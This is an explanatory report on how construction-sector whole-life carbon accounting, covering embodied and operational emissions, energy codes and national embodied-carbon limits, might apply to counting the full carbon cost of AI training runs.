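# Embodied and operational carbon in AI training: what the construction sector's experience suggests for counting the full cost of a training run

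## Embodied and operational emissions in buildings and in AI training

Embodied carbon is the greenhouse gas emitted in making, transporting, installing, maintaining and disposing of a thing, such as a building or a computer. Operational carbon comes from the energy needed to run it. Whole-life carbon is the sum of the two over the thing's full life. The terms come from construction. *Whole life carbon assessment for the built environment* (Sturgis, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), a professional standard from the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors, cites a UN Environment Programme estimate that the built environment's embodied carbon made up about 12% of global CO2 emissions in 2021, and its operational carbon about 28%. Building rules long dealt mainly with operational carbon.

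AI training also causes both operational and embodied emissions. To train a large model, a developer runs thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and generating the electricity for them causes operational carbon. Making the chips and building the data centre that houses them had already caused embodied carbon. AI laws that cover training mostly count the calculations and leave out the chips and buildings. This raises the questions of whether AI governance has the gap that building standards had, and what a complete account of one training run would contain.

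### A phone as an example

Apple's *iPhone 17 Product Environmental Report* (2025) lists the phone's footprint as 55 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), covering production, transport, three years of use and end of life. CO2e puts all greenhouse gases on one scale by counting each gas as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming, normally over 100 years.

Charging accounts for about 18% of the 55 kg, or 10 kg, which is the phone's operational carbon. The remaining 45 kg is embodied. About 42 kg of it comes from materials, factory processes and factory electricity, about 2 kg from transport, and less than 1 kg from recycling. Factory electricity counts as embodied because it was used to make the phone, not to run it.

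Keeping the phone for six years instead of three roughly doubles the charging emissions, to 20 kg, and does not change the manufacturing emissions. The total rises to 65 kg, but emissions per year of use fall from about 18 kg to 11 kg. Spreading a one-time emission over the years of use, or over the work a thing does, is called amortisation.

### The whole-life identity

The same sum works for anything with a working life:

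**whole-life carbon = emissions of making + (yearly energy × emissions per kWh × years) + upkeep + disposal**

In symbols, W = M + (E × c × T) + U + D. M, U and D are in kilograms of CO2e and together make up embodied carbon. E is the energy use in kilowatt-hours (kWh) per year, c is the carbon intensity of that energy in kilograms of CO2e per kWh, and T is the number of years. Their product is operational carbon. For buildings, the convention also counts emissions from water supply as operational.

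The formula treats E and c as constant, but both change over several decades. Where a grid replaces coal and gas with cleaner sources, emissions fall in later years, so a careful assessor calculates each year separately and adds up the results. Assessors of buildings fix T by convention, so two offices are assessed over the same number of years, however long their owners expect them to last.

Window glazing, which Sturgis and colleagues mention, shows why the full sum is useful. A third pane of glass raises M and lowers E. It reduces whole-life carbon only if the energy saved each year, times c, times T, exceeds the emissions from making, replacing and disposing of the pane. Suppose the pane adds 60 kg to M and saves 20 kWh a year (invented figures). On a grid at 0.3 kg per kWh, it saves 6 kg a year and offsets its own emissions in ten years. On a grid at 0.05 kg per kWh, it saves 1 kg a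 year and needs sixty years, and the window will probably be replaced before then.

As electricity gets cleaner, embodied carbon makes up a larger share of the total. It already accounts for most of a phone's carbon. In data centres, operational carbon has dominated. *Whole Life Carbon Assessments for Data Centres* (2023), a paper from the European data centre trade association EUDCA, cites estimates that operation causes as much as 95% of a data centre's annual carbon. That share depends on the power supply. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that embodied carbon can exceed operational carbon for computers that run at high utilisation on renewable energy.

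### What a training run is

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training starts with more or less random values. Chips then process text or other data, measure how far the model's output is from the desired output, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. They repeat these steps an enormous number of times. A training run is one such job, from start to finish, with a fixed configuration.

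A training run includes some testing. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, analysed the logs of Moshi, a speech model developed by the French laboratory Kyutai. Across the logged runs, 90% of the computing went into adjusting parameters and 10% into checking the results during training.

A released model normally needs several stages of training. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) describes these stages for Olmo 3, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers first train on a very large body of text (pretraining), then on more carefully chosen data, then on example answers. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and a checker rewards the correct ones. The final run is the training of the released model itself through all these stages.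 Development compute is the compute used for experiments, tuning and failed runs before and around the final run. Development can involve many runs. The Moshi logs contain 3,534, and they do not cover the text model on which Moshi is built.

Developers and regulators measure compute, the amount of calculation, in two main ways. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, that is, one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. A GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour (GPU stands for graphics processing unit, the commonest type of chip for this work). A run on 8 GPUs for 10 hours takes 80 GPU-hours. To convert, one multiplies:

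**FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 seconds × operations per second that the chip actually achieves**

The last term varies by chip and program, and it is lower than the manufacturer's advertised peak rate. GPU-hours on different chips are therefore not interchangeable, so Morrison and colleagues report 8.3 million GPU-hours on Nvidia chips for training and experiments separately from 4.9 million on AMD chips for generating training data.

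### Matching the stages

Construction assessors divide a building's life into the lettered stages set out in the European standard EN 15978. The table pairs each stage with the nearest part of a training run.

| Stage of a building's life | What it covers | Nearest counterpart for a training run | Type of carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product (A1–A3) | Raw materials, transport to the factory, manufacturing | Making chips, memory and servers | Embodied |
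| Construction (A4–A5) | Transport to the site, building work, waste | Building the data centre, installing the servers | Embodied |
| Use: upkeep (B1–B5) | Maintenance, repair, replacement, refurbishment | Replacing failed chips and worn-out cooling or power equipment | Embodied |
| Use: energy and water (B6–B7) | Heating, lighting, water supply | Electricity for the chips, the servers and their cooling | Operational |
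| End of life (C1–C4) | Demolition, waste processing, disposal | Recycling or disposing of servers; in the end, demolishing the data centre | Embodied |

The match is loose in a few places. A data centre is itself a building and goes through all the stages in the left-hand column. More important, a building is an object and a training run is an activity. The run has no materials of its own; it occupies chips and a data centre that did other work before and will do other work afterwards, much as a taxi ride uses up a small part of the taxi. Nor does a finished model, which is a file of numbers, have embodied carbon. Only hardware and buildings do, and the run takes a share of theirs. *OpenDC-STEAM* (2026), a study of data-centre design, gives the usual rule: the share equals the fraction of the hardware's total lifetime that the work takes up. For a run, the identity becomes:

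**carbon of a run = (electricity × emissions per kWh) + (fraction of the equipment's lifetime × embodied carbon of the equipment)**

The construction convention for design work also fits AI poorly. Building standards have a stage for surveys and design, A0, which assessors generally set at zero because drawing up plans emits very little. The AI equivalent is development compute, which can be most of the total. Final training took less than 4% of the compute that went into Moshi, so setting development compute at zero would leave out more than 96%.

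Researchers have covered the stages unevenly. *From Cradle to Cloud* (2026), a review of 61 works on AI's environmental footprint, counts 31 that deal with training, 25 with data-centre infrastructure, 20 with hardware manufacturing, 8 with experimentation and 8 with end of life. Most of the 25 infrastructure works treat the data centre only as a multiplier on electricity use and leave out the embodied emissions of its concrete, steel and cooling plant. The multiplier is power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total electricity use divided by its computers' electricity use. The Olmo 3 cluster had a PUE of 1.2, so the site used another 0.2 kilowatt-hours on cooling and other overheads for every kilowatt-hour its computers used.

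### Drawing the boundary

Life-cycle assessment (LCA), set out in ISO 14040 and 14044, is the standard method for adding up environmental impacts from raw materials to disposal. Apple used it for the phone, and López-Rauhut and colleagues used it for Moshi. The assessor first names the service to assess, which for Moshi was developing and publicly releasing a speech model with a delay of 200 milliseconds. The assessor then sets the system boundary, the list of activities the account includes.

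The account of Moshi's emissions included experiments, failed runs, the final run and server production, but excluded data collection, hardware disposal and all use of the model after release. Morrison and colleagues included the generation of synthetic training data for Olmo 3, and estimated embodied carbon from the GPUs. Neither account covers construction of the data centre. These choices are reasonable if readers can see them, but totals with different boundaries are not comparable. The phrase "life cycle" does not make the boundary clear. *From Cradle to Cloud* found that some AI papers use it for only training and inference (running the finished model for users), while others also include data collection and hardware.

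Companies instead draw the boundary around an organisation. The GHG Protocol, which issues widely used standards for company emissions accounts, sorts emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 is a company's direct emissions, such as those from its own generators. Scope 2 is emissions from generating the electricity, heat or steam that it buys. Scope 3 is all other emissions in its value chain, including those from its suppliers and from customers' use of its products. The Protocol's corporate standard requires companies to report Scopes 1 and 2 but lets them choose whether and how to account for Scope 3.

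Sturgis and colleagues note that, for a building's owner, embodied carbon usually falls under Scope 3 and operational carbon under Scopes 1 and 2. The same goes for a developer that owns its data centres, which must report emissions from electricity but has discretion over reporting those from chips. Many developers rent instead. Kyutai trained Moshi on the cloud company Scaleway's machines, and Cirrascale hosts the facility that houses the Olmo 3 cluster. A tenant would normally place even the electricity in Scope 3, as part of a service it buys. The same tonne of emissions can also count as a chip maker's Scope 1 and again as the Scope 3 of the cloud company and of its customer, so adding up company reports does not give the footprint of a run.

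### Compute, energy and carbon

Compute, energy and carbon are poor guides to one another. During reinforcement learning for one of the Olmo 3 models, one group of GPUs generated answers and another updated the parameters. Both groups used the same number of GPU-hours, but the first consumed 3,575 kWh and the second 768 kWh, largely because the second spent most of its time waiting for the first.

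Carbon emissions can differ between models even more than energy use does. Olmo 3 as a whole took about 12.3 gigawatt-hours and caused 4,251 tonnes of CO2e, while Moshi took 5 gigawatt-hours and caused 319 tonnes. Olmo 3 used about two and a half times the energy and emitted thirteen times as much. The boundaries differ a little, as above, and López-Rauhut and colleagues had to assume the chips' power draw, which Morrison and colleagues measured, but most of the gap comes from the grid. The Olmo 3 cluster is in Texas, where it uses electricity at 0.332 kg of CO2 per kWh. Moshi's was in Paris, and France generates much of its power from nuclear plants.

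Embodied impacts made up a larger share of Moshi's greenhouse gas emissions than of its energy use, mainly because semiconductor factories release fluorinated gases and other chemicals during manufacturing. Measuring only energy use leaves out these emissions.

A rule may count one of the three for reasons unrelated to the other two. Lawmakers who set thresholds in FLOP chose the unit mainly because compute roughly indicates what a model can do. The data centre's location does not matter for that purpose, and the same run would have the same FLOP count in Paris as in Texas.

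## What green building standards measured and why they left out materials

Fuel shortages led regulators to limit energy use in buildings. In the early 1970s the United States used a third of its energy to heat, cool and light buildings and to provide services such as hot water. In the winter of 1972–73 local shortages of oil, gas and electricity closed schools and factories. Several states wanted rules, and state building officials asked the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to draft some. Jim Heldenbrand, who managed the project, tells its history in NIST's *Design and Evaluation Criteria for Energy Conservation in New Buildings*.

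### The first energy codes

Before the Bureau published its energy criteria in February 1974, shortly after the Arab oil embargo, American building codes had dealt only with life safety. The criteria gave designers three options. They could follow a standard for each component, such as the walls, the heating system and the lighting. They could instead calculate the yearly energy need of a building that met those standards, then design any building that served the same purpose and needed no more energy. The third option added a bonus of up to half the energy that solar or wind equipment supplied. Under the second option, a designer could double the concrete in an office block without penalty, as long as its yearly energy need did not rise.

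ASHRAE, an engineering society, turned the criteria into its Standard 90-75 in August 1975. Over roughly the next decade, all 50 states adopted regulations based on that standard or on codes that drew on it. The embargo sped up a policy that had already begun. An Encyclopedia.com entry on energy codes traces the first such code to a 1971 order requiring the federal housing department to cut the permitted heat loss of a typical home by about a third. That rule also concerned heat loss from a finished home.

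### European certificates and nearly zero-energy buildings

Climate was part of the motive in Europe, where the recitals of the European Union's *Directive 2002/91/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002) mention carbon dioxide and the Kyoto Protocol. The directive required member states to set minimum energy requirements and ensure that buyers and tenants could see an energy performance certificate when a building was built, sold or let. It defined energy performance as the actual or estimated energy consumption for a standard use of the building, including heating, hot water, cooling, ventilation and lighting. A CO2 indicator was optional. The directive even defined a building partly by its operation, as a roofed construction with walls "for which energy is used to condition the indoor climate".

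Member states could exempt temporary buildings with a planned life of two years or less. This makes sense for saving energy, since such a building will never use much. But the building is one of the worst cases for whole-life emissions, because all the emissions from its materials fall on two years of use unless someone reuses the parts.

The European Union's *Directive 2010/31/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) required all new buildings to be "nearly zero-energy" by the end of 2020. Such a building needs very little energy and gets most of it from renewable sources. Each country had to define the term with a figure in kilowatt-hours of primary energy per square metre per year. Primary energy is energy before any conversion, so it includes the fuel a power station burns to deliver each unit of electricity.

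This directive included a life-cycle calculation of financial cost. Governments had to aim for the "cost-optimal" level of performance, the one with the lowest cost over a building's economic life, counting investment, maintenance, energy and disposal. The calculation therefore included the price of a thicker wall but not the emissions from making it.

### Passivhaus, BREEAM and LEED

The founders of voluntary schemes were free to choose what to measure. Passivhaus, a German standard for houses that need almost no heating, is the strictest of these schemes about energy. The first Passivhaus, a terrace of four homes in Darmstadt, was ready in October 1991, with 275 mm of polystyrene on its outer walls and krypton-filled triple glazing. The Passive House Institute certifies a house that needs at most 15 kWh per square metre a year for heating and 120 kWh of primary energy for all uses, and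 that passes an airtightness test. The list of end uses in *Passive House (1990)*, an entry in the International Energy Agency's policy database, includes household appliances, which the European definition did not name, but leaves out the manufacture of the polystyrene and glazing.

BREEAM, which the UK's Building Research Establishment first published in 1990, and LEED, which the US Green Building Council launched in 1998, rate buildings by adding up credits in categories such as energy, water and materials. Developers chose which materials credits to pursue, and the early ones mostly rewarded features such as recycled content or timber from well-managed forests. LEED required every rated building to meet a minimum energy standard, but recycled content was optional, and LEED measured it as a share of the cost of materials. A project could earn a high rating in either scheme without anyone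 estimating its embodied carbon. By 2023, according to EUDCA, both schemes had criteria for reporting a carbon assessment.

| Instrument | What it measured | Unit | What fell outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| US criteria of 1974 and ASHRAE 90-75 | Energy needed to run a new building | Energy per year | All materials and building work |
| EU certificates, 2002 | Energy for heating, hot water, cooling, ventilation, lighting | A numerical energy indicator; CO2 optional | Materials; in most cases appliances |
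| EU nearly zero-energy buildings, 2010 | The same uses, with credit for renewable supply | kWh of primary energy per m² per year | Materials, except as a cost in money |
| Passivhaus | Heating demand; primary energy for all uses, appliances included | kWh per m² per year | Materials |
| Early BREEAM and LEED | Many topics, energy among them | Credits or points | Embodied carbon as a quantity |

### Why the rules stopped at energy in use

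Occupants pay for the energy a building uses through monthly bills, while the cost of the energy used to make its steel is hidden in the building's price. European lawmakers relied on the visibility of bills in 2002, when they noted that billing occupants for their actual consumption could help save energy. Visible bills explain why people wanted rules on energy in use, and energy shortages explain it better. Neither explains why the rules could not also cover materials. Steel and cement makers pay very large energy bills, so the information existed at the factory. The cost of energy in use was also hidden from buyers, and the European energy certificate was necessary only because they could not see a home's future bills.

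Meters matter less than they seem to, because a code applies before a building exists and the designer has to calculate its consumption. In the early 1970s the methods for doing this were poor. Engineers worked out the heating load for the coldest weather and added a margin. Tamami Kusuda at the Bureau wrote a program that followed heat through a building under changing weather, and his colleagues checked it against full-size structures in a 70,000-cubic-foot chamber. NIST credits this work with showing that the method was reliable. The embodied carbon of a finished wall can't be metered to check a calculation in this way, but it could still be calculated using evidence from factories.

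Poor product data is a stronger reason, though research on embodied energy goes back a long way. *Embodied GHG emissions of buildings* (Röck, Saade et al., 2020) points to work from 1922 and a 1980 handbook of energy use in building construction. In *Life-Cycle Energy Analysis* (1997), Feist fully inventoried the Darmstadt house from its working drawings and the bills for its materials, and found that published figures for the energy needed to make a given material varied substantially. A careful researcher could assess one house, but a regulator needs figures that two assessors would agree on and a supplier could not easily dispute. Such figures came later. The international standards for life-cycle assessment date from the 1990s, and environmental product declarations (EPDs), verified statements of a product's life-cycle impacts, spread after them.

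Responsibility was also divided. Röck and colleagues note that official statistics count the running of buildings under "buildings" and the making of them under "industry", so a design that used less cement would not help an official meet a target for buildings. A typical project also has many suppliers, and none of them is responsible for the whole. Yet much the same is true of electricity, whose emissions occur at power stations that neither the designer nor the occupant controls. Energy codes still addressed those emissions by limiting how much electricity a building needs, and a limit on materials per square metre could have worked the same way. Habit probably played a part as well. A European directive of December 1988 on construction products called for works that would need little energy in use, and the 2002 directive cited that requirement.

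The best reason for leaving out materials was that operation had the larger impact. Röck and colleagues report that earlier studies put the ratio of embodied to operational impacts at about 1 to 10, which made materials smaller than the error in forecasting how much energy the occupants would use. Feist calculated that producing a terraced house built to Germany's 1984 insulation rules took about 5% of the energy it would consume over 80 years. Production took 1,171 kWh of primary energy per square metre for that house and 1,391 kWh for the first Passivhaus. The Passivhaus's insulation, windows, ventilation and heat recovery accounted for 217 kWh of this and saved 123 kWh every year, so in less than two years they saved more energy than their production had used. Over 80 years the Passivhaus would use less than a third as much energy in total. A legislator who read Feist's figures in 1997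 had good grounds to regulate heating first.

Counting only operating energy would have given the wrong answer for one house in the same study. Feist included a "self-sufficient" house in Freiburg that ran without a grid connection, using solar collectors, photovoltaic panels, a lead battery and stored hydrogen. With a yearly demand of zero, it would have ranked first on every measure in the table. But making and replacing its equipment, with new batteries every 10 years and new panels every 20, took so much energy that its 80-year total was higher than the Passivhaus's.

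Some researchers dispute that embodied energy was small even in the ordinary case. Crawford and Stephan argue that earlier assessments of passive houses greatly underestimated it because their methods were incomplete. They analysed one passive house with a hybrid method, which generally fills gaps in factory data with statistics for the whole economy, and found that it could use more energy over time than a standard house of the same shape and structure. Feist's institute, which promotes the passive house standard, concludes the opposite in Passipedia's *Embodied energy and the Passive House Standard*, where it finds that the extra manufacturing energy is small compared with the savings and that operating energy still predominates. The dispute is largely about the system boundary, and one house cannot settle it, but it does mean that the old ratio of 1 to 10 depended partly on what researchers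 were able to count.

### How large the missing part is

To measure how the balance between embodied and operational carbon had shifted, Röck and colleagues gathered more than 650 life-cycle assessments of buildings from the literature. They discarded all refurbishments and any assessments with unclear scope, implausible results or no greenhouse gas figures. That left 238 cases from 54 studies, made up of 186 residential buildings and 52 offices. They converted every result to kilograms of CO2e per square metre of gross floor area per year over a 50-year life, and sorted the buildings into three classes by energy performance.

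In buildings that met current energy rules, embodied emissions averaged 20–25% of the life-cycle total. In highly efficient buildings they averaged 45–50%, and in extreme cases they passed 90%. The share rose partly because operational emissions fell. But in homes, embodied emissions also grew in absolute terms, from 6.7 kg per square metre a year in both older and current-standard buildings to 11.2 kg in the most efficient.

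In offices, by contrast, embodied emissions fell from 17.3 kg in the older class to about 12 kg in the newer ones. That fall is doubtful, because more than nine-tenths of the older offices came from two studies, one in Japan and one in the United States, whose method starts from economy-wide statistics and tends to give higher results.

Timing makes embodied carbon more important. A new building emits most of its embodied carbon before anyone moves in. In the same sample, these early emissions averaged 253 kg per square metre for buildings at the current standard and 377 kg for highly efficient ones. Operation then added 26 kg a year in the standard buildings and 15 kg in the efficient ones, so operational emissions overtook embodied ones after about 10 years in the standard buildings but only in year 35 in the efficient ones. The researchers assumed constant emissions from energy. If the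 grid gets cleaner by 2% a year, operational emissions take even longer to overtake embodied ones.

These comparisons are between different buildings, not the same building with and without added insulation. Three-quarters of the cases are European. The studies also differ in which life-cycle stages they include and which databases they use, and Röck and colleagues could not fully correct for this. These limitations are unlikely to explain the increase in the embodied share, since it appears in both European and Asian cases and in both homes and offices. The amount of extra embodied carbon is less certain. Some buildings in the sample had low total emissions without a high embodied share, so efficient buildings don't necessarily require as much extra embodied carbon as the averages suggest.

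Worldwide figures are rougher. UNEP's *Global Status Report for Buildings and Construction 2025–2026* (2026) puts operational emissions at 9.9 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2024. Making the cement, steel and aluminium used in buildings emitted another 2.1 billion tonnes, or around 18% of the combined total, and this has hardly changed since 2015. The report also gives the 2.1 billion tonnes as 9% of global emissions, which is inconsistent with its other figures. It gives the 9.9 billion tonnes as about 26% of the world's energy-related emissions, which would make 2.1 billion tonnes between 5% and 6%.

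Estimates that include more materials and the construction work are higher. EUDCA cites a 2021 figure of 10%, and Röck and colleagues cite one of 11% for making construction products. The estimates vary because buildings use many thousands of materials and most estimates cover only a few. UNEP tracks the sector's progress with seven indicators, including energy intensity and investment in efficiency. None of them covers embodied carbon, although countries such as Denmark and France now limit it by law.

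### An illustrative building

A hypothetical building shows how the embodied share of emissions changes. Making it emits 600 kg of CO2e per square metre, towards the upper end of UNEP's range for recent European buildings (310 to 700 kg over their lifetime). It uses 60 kWh of electricity per square metre a year for 60 years, or 3,600 kWh per square metre in total. For simplicity, the example leaves out repairs and demolition and assumes that the grid's carbon intensity stays constant.

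At 200 g of CO2e per kWh, operation emits 3,600 × 0.2 = 720 kg. Adding the 600 kg of embodied carbon brings the total to 1,320 kg, so the embodied share is about 45%. The 200 g figure is realistic, since Feist's *Energy efficiency and greenhouse gas emissions over the life cycle* uses 198 g as the average for German heat-pump electricity over the next 40 years. At 50 g, operation emits 180 kg and the embodied share is 600 ÷ 780, or about 77%.

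| Case | Embodied (kg/m²) | Operational (kg/m²) | Total (kg/m²) | Embodied share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 kWh a year, 200 g per kWh | 600 | 720 | 1,320 | 45% |
| 60 kWh a year, 50 g per kWh | 600 | 180 | 780 | 77% |
| 30 kWh a year, 200 g per kWh | 600 | 360 | 960 | 63% |
| 30 kWh a year, 200 g, with 40 kg of extra insulation | 640 | 360 | 1,000 | 64% |
| 30 kWh a year, 50 g, with 40 kg of extra insulation | 640 | 90 | 730 | 88% |

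Embodied carbon is 600 kg in each of the first three rows. Its share of the total rises from 45% to 77% with cleaner power and to 63% with lower demand, because the total falls in both cases. EUDCA expects the same shift in data centres as operators buy cleaner power.

The last two rows add the materials that may be needed to reduce demand. At 200 g per kWh, insulation with 40 kg of embodied carbon saves 360 kg in operation. At 50 g it saves 90 kg, which is still more than the 40 kg. The insulation breaks even at about 22 g per kWh (40 kg divided by the 1,800 kWh saved), and most grids emit more than that.

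Whether halving a building's energy demand lowers its total emissions depends on how much extra material it takes. The gap in upfront emissions between Röck's two groups was 124 kg per square metre. If halving demand added that much, the total at 50 g per kWh would be 814 kg, compared with 780 kg for the less efficient building, and the more efficient building would have the lower total only above about 70 g per kWh. Insulation alone appears to add much less. Feist calculates that 200 mm on an old brick wall adds about 0.39 kg per square metre of wall a year over 40 years, or 16 kg in all, and that with a heat pump it saves that much in about two years.

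Feist also objects to judging a building by the embodied share of its total emissions. He argues that an assessor should compare the emissions from making something with the operating emissions it saves, not with those that remain. A building that needed no energy would have an embodied share of 100% whether its materials had emitted 300 kg per square metre or 1,200, even though total emissions would be four times higher in the second case.

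## How building rules were extended to materials

Several governments now limit the emissions from making a building as well as the energy it uses. Before governments could set these limits, assessors needed a common method of calculation, manufacturers had to publish comparable figures for their products, and someone had to supply figures for products that had none. Some governments also made builders declare their results for a few years before capping emissions.

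### A common method

Most European rules are based on EN 15978, the 2011 standard that sets out the lettered stages. The assessor multiplies the quantity of each material or process by its emissions per unit, stage by stage, and adds up the results. Besides stages A1 to C4, the standard has a stage D for benefits after the building's life, such as recycling its steel.

The standard leaves open which parts of a building to count and for how long. In the UK, the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors settles these points for the profession in its 2023 standard. For the European Union, the European Commission settles them in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/52* (2026), which took effect on 24 May 2026. The regulation sets a 50-year period and lists the stages and building parts that every country must include.

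The regulation still lets each country count replacements as a decimal or as a whole number, so results for the same building can differ between countries. Suppose a floor covering has 100 kg of embodied carbon and lasts 30 years. Over 50 years it needs 50 ÷ 30 − 1 = 0.67 replacements, which adds 67 kg, or 100 kg in a country that rounds up to one replacement.

### Product declarations

The emissions per unit come from manufacturers' environmental product declarations (EPDs). A manufacturer collects data on a factory's materials, fuel and output, and an assessor uses the data to calculate environmental impacts per unit of product. An independent verifier checks the work before publication. StopWaste (2024), a public agency in California, compares an EPD to a nutrition label. A product with high emissions can still have a valid EPD.

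Environmental product declarations (EPDs) can be compared only if they follow the same product category rule. For construction products in Europe, the core rule is EN 15804, and narrower rules cover particular materials. A category rule sets the unit (one cubic metre for concrete), which life-cycle stages to include, and how to divide a factory's emissions among its products. If a steelworks sells slag to cement makers, for example, any emissions the rule assigns to the slag no longer count against the steel. Some researchers have proposed a category rule for AI models too.

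California's building code uses EPDs directly to limit emissions from concrete. It sets a maximum per cubic metre for each class of concrete, and a project may meet the limits on average. Suppose a builder pours 1,000 cubic metres of a medium-strength mix with an EPD value of 400 kg per cubic metre, against a limit of 566, and 200 cubic metres of a stronger mix at 720 kg, against a limit of 701. (The two EPD values are invented.) The stronger mix exceeds its limit, but the project complies because its concrete emits 544 tonnes in total, less than the 706 tonnes allowed.

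### Default values

Many products have no environmental product declaration (EPD), so governments publish substitute values. Denmark's building regulations include a table of them, and assessors may use either the table or an EPD. The European framework ranks data sources, with figures that manufacturers declare under EU product law first and default values last.

The default value used for products without published data affects which manufacturers publish. Suppose three factories make the same product with emissions of 200, 300 and 400 kg, and the default is the average, 300 kg. The factory emitting 400 kg has no reason to publish, since its customers can use the lower default. The emissions counted for the three products then average 267 kg, although the true average is 300 kg. If the default is 450 kg, all three factories gain by publishing and the average is correct. The European Commission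 therefore requires countries to base generic data on conservative assumptions, so that products using generic data do not gain an unfair advantage over products with their own data.

High default values disadvantage builders when few product declarations exist. The French trial scheme E+C- penalised projects that used default data, even when manufacturers had not produced declarations. Under RE2020, the building regulation that followed in 2022, France decided to suspend the penalty at first and bring it back from 2028, according to the French government's *Impact carbone les derniers arbitrages de la RE 2020 décryptés*. The government's published method for RE2020 also has a separate indicator for emissions calculated from default data and flat-rate values, so readers can see how much of a building's total is based on evidence about the actual products.

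### Legal limits

Denmark introduced its first limit on 1 January 2023 as the first in a series of steps, according to *Klimapåvirkning fra nybyggeri* (2023), an Aalborg University report. The limit was 12 kg of CO2e per square metre a year for every type of building, but it applied only to buildings above 1,000 square metres, according to the Danish Ministry of Social Affairs and Housing. The current limits, in Retsinformation's *Bekendtgørelse om ændring af bekendtgørelse om bygningsreglement 2018 (BR18)*, apply to permit applications from 1 July 2025 and also cover smaller buildings. They are 6.7 kg for detached and terraced houses, 7.5 kg for apartment blocks, offices, shops and warehouses, 8.0 kg for most other buildings, and 4.0 kg for small holiday homes. Transport to the site and building work have a separate limit of 1.5 kg.

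In *Tillægsaftale om national strategi for bæredygtigt byggeri* (2024), the Danish government and five other parties set the average limit at 7.1 kg so that about 85% of the buildings it covers would have to do better than in 2021. They could choose that share because they had data on what builders were already achieving. The agreement also foresees limits of 6.4 kg in 2027 and 5.8 kg in 2029, but *Byggesagsbehandlerens rolle*, a leaflet for municipal staff from Social- og Boligstyrelsen, describes these values as signposts that are not finally decided. Two engineers wrote in Børsen's *Nye klimakrav i byggeriet nærmer sig* (2026) that builders were still waiting for a decision on the 2027 limit in June 2026.

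France caps materials and energy separately. For materials, the table from the French government (2024) sets the following average limits in kg per square metre over 50 years, which regulators adjust for the features of each project:

| Building type | 2022–2024 | 2025–2027 | 2028–2030 | From 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houses | 640 | 530 | 475 | 415 |
| Apartment blocks | 740 | 650 | 580 | 490 |
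| Offices | 980 | 810 | 710 | 600 |
| Schools | 900 | 770 | 680 | 590 |

The limits on emissions from materials fall by 34% to 39% over the nine years. *RE2020 Performance Environnementale* (2024), a guide from the French construction-quality agency AQC, puts the cap on emissions from energy at 260 kg in the current period for apartments without district heating, down from 560. A new French apartment block may therefore emit two and a half times as much through its materials as through its energy use.

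The Netherlands has a broader measure, the MPG, which converts many kinds of environmental damage from materials into a notional cost per square metre a year. On 1 July 2026 the government tightened the limit for offices by 15% and extended the requirement to schools, shops, healthcare buildings and industrial buildings. On the same day the number of impact categories rose from 11 to 19, according to *Assessment Method for Environmental Performance of Buildings version 2.0 in effect today*, a notice from Stichting NMD, the foundation that runs the Dutch product database. This changed the products' scores, so scores from June and July are not directly comparable. To prepare for the change, the foundation had required suppliers of new data since 2021 to cover both sets of categories.

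The European Union's recast buildings directive, Directive (EU) 2024/1275, requires builders in all member states to calculate a new building's life-cycle global warming potential, which is its whole-life carbon per square metre of useful floor area, and disclose it in the energy performance certificate. This applies from 1 January 2028 to new buildings above 1,000 square metres and from 1 January 2030 to all new buildings. Governments must publish roadmaps for introducing limits by 1 January 2027. Each country can decide the scope of those limits, according to the memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Annex III to Directive (EU) 2024/1275* (2025). The Dutch will run two calculations side by side because the European one covers only greenhouse gases, according to Stichting NMD's *Parliamentary letter on EPBD*.

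California has had embodied carbon rules for large non-residential buildings since July 2024. The size threshold fell from 100,000 to 50,000 square feet (about 4,600 square metres) in January 2026. The California Building Standards Commission's *Final Express Terms for Proposed Building Standards* (2026) keeps three ways to comply. A project that alters or extends a building can keep at least 45% of the existing structure and enclosure. Any project can instead use products whose environmental product declarations (EPDs) are within set limits, or show through a life-cycle assessment that its embodied carbon is at least 10% below that of a similar reference building.

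Voluntary certification schemes have also put more emphasis on materials. LEED v5, which the US Green Building Council launched in April 2025, requires new buildings to calculate the emissions from making their structure, enclosure and paving, and awards points for reducing them. A project with high calculated emissions can still earn a certificate. Version 7 of BREEAM gives whole-life carbon more weight than earlier versions did.

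### What the limits are measured in

Every national carbon limit described here divides emissions by floor area, and most cover a fixed period. The Danish limit of 7.5 kg per square metre a year over 50 years equals a total of 375 kg per square metre. Comparing such totals between countries is risky, as the following limits show.

| Limit | kg CO2e per m² | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
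| Denmark, apartments and offices | 375 | 50 years | Making and replacing materials, energy in use, waste treatment |
| France, apartments, 2025–2027 | 650 | 50 years | Materials and building work; energy has its own cap |
| Sweden, apartments (proposed for 2030) | 235 | None | Materials and building work up to completion |
| California, offices (draft of July 2026) | 660 | 60 years | Embodied carbon of at least the structure and enclosure |

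The French limit looks looser than the Danish one, even though the Danish limit also has to cover energy. Part of the gap may be real, but the two countries also use different product data, count different building parts and measure floor area differently. France also gives less weight to emissions that occur later in the building's life, which the EU regulation allows countries to do when they check a limit.

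Dividing emissions by floor area makes buildings of different sizes comparable, but it does not limit their size. A limit of 6.7 kg per square metre a year allows a 100-square-metre house to emit 33.5 tonnes over 50 years and a 200-square-metre house to emit 67. Designers also have an incentive to add floor area that needs little material. To limit this, Denmark counts balconies and outside stairs at 25% of their area and enclosed garages of houses at 50%.

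Thomas Juul Jensen, who runs the brick manufacturer Egernsund Wienerberger, argues in Børsen's *Klimaregnskabet stopper efter 50 år, men det gør bygningen ikke* (2026) that the fixed 50-year period is unfair to buildings that last much longer, and cites Copenhagen's Round Tower, which has stood since 1642. He has a point about the annual figure, since 300 kg of embodied carbon per square metre works out to 6 kg a year over 50 years but would be 3 kg a year over 100.

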